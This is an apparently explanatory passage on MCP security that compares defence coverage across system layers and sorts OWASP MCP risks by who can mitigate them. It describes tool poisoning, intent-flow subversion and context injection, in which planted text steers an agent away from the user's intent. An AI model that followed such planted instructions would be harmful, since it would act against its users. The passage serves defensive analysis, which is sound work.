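Two groups have tried to work out where each MCP risk can be stopped. Rostamzadeh and colleagues assigned each of 49 attacks to the part of the system that could first prevent it, then judged which attacks each of 13 defences could address. The table shows the best result any one defence achieved for each part.

| Part of the system | Highest share of attacks that one defence covers |
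|---|---|
| Registries and the supply of servers | 100% |
| MCP server | 50% |
| Network connection | 50% |
| Model | 44% |
| Host application | 38% |
| MCP client | 36% |

These defences cover the client and the host application least, and the provider largely takes over both when it runs an MCP connection. The developer then has to depend on the provider for the checks that the defences are least able to supply.

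The percentages are rough. Rostamzadeh and colleagues judged each defence by its design and didn't test how many attacks it would stop. The network category contains only four attacks, so each one changes the score by 25 percentage points. The paper is also inconsistent about this category, since only one defence covers any network attacks according to the text, but three do according to the table. Combining defences might work better than the best single one, but the table doesn't show by how much.

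In *Where Does MCP Security End?*, Krakauer and Schaad (2026) start from ten MCP risks listed by OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance. For each risk, they ask whether a developer could write a test to prove a control works, whether an attacker could get past the control without finding a bug, and whether it fails only against threats from outside the server. If none of these questions settles the matter, they ask whether unusual wording or unpredictable model behaviour could defeat the control.

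They conclude that a server's developer can address five of the ten risks, including stolen credentials and excessive permissions. Two more, missing audit records and unauthorised servers, need a gateway that covers several servers, because one server can't monitor the others. They place the last three beyond any server or gateway:

- *Tool poisoning:* someone puts harmful instructions in a tool's description.
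- *Intent flow subversion:* text in the context steers the agent away from what the user wanted.
- *Context injection and over-sharing:* the model's context contains data that the current task shouldn't expose.

Krakauer and Schaad trace all three to MCP's use of the same channel for data and instructions. They examined a company's file-transfer server whose developers tried to mark outside content as untrusted, but failed because the protocol had no way to carry or recognise the marks. This is a single case, and one of its observers took part in the project, but it shows that even a competent team can fail to solve the problem.

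They argue that only a change to the protocol can remove these risks, but such a change would probably not be enough, because the problem lies at least as much in how models read their context as in how the text gets there. Even if MCP carried the marks perfectly, a model could still ignore them and follow the planted text. Hosted web search has the same weakness without using MCP.

The analysis also leaves out defences in the host application, where the shop can still keep private data out of conversations that contain untrusted text. The company in the case study considered hiding sensitive fields, but decided against it because its users needed them.

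Neither analysis covers `file_search`, because its calls don't use MCP. For that tool, someone at the shop should read each document before uploading it.
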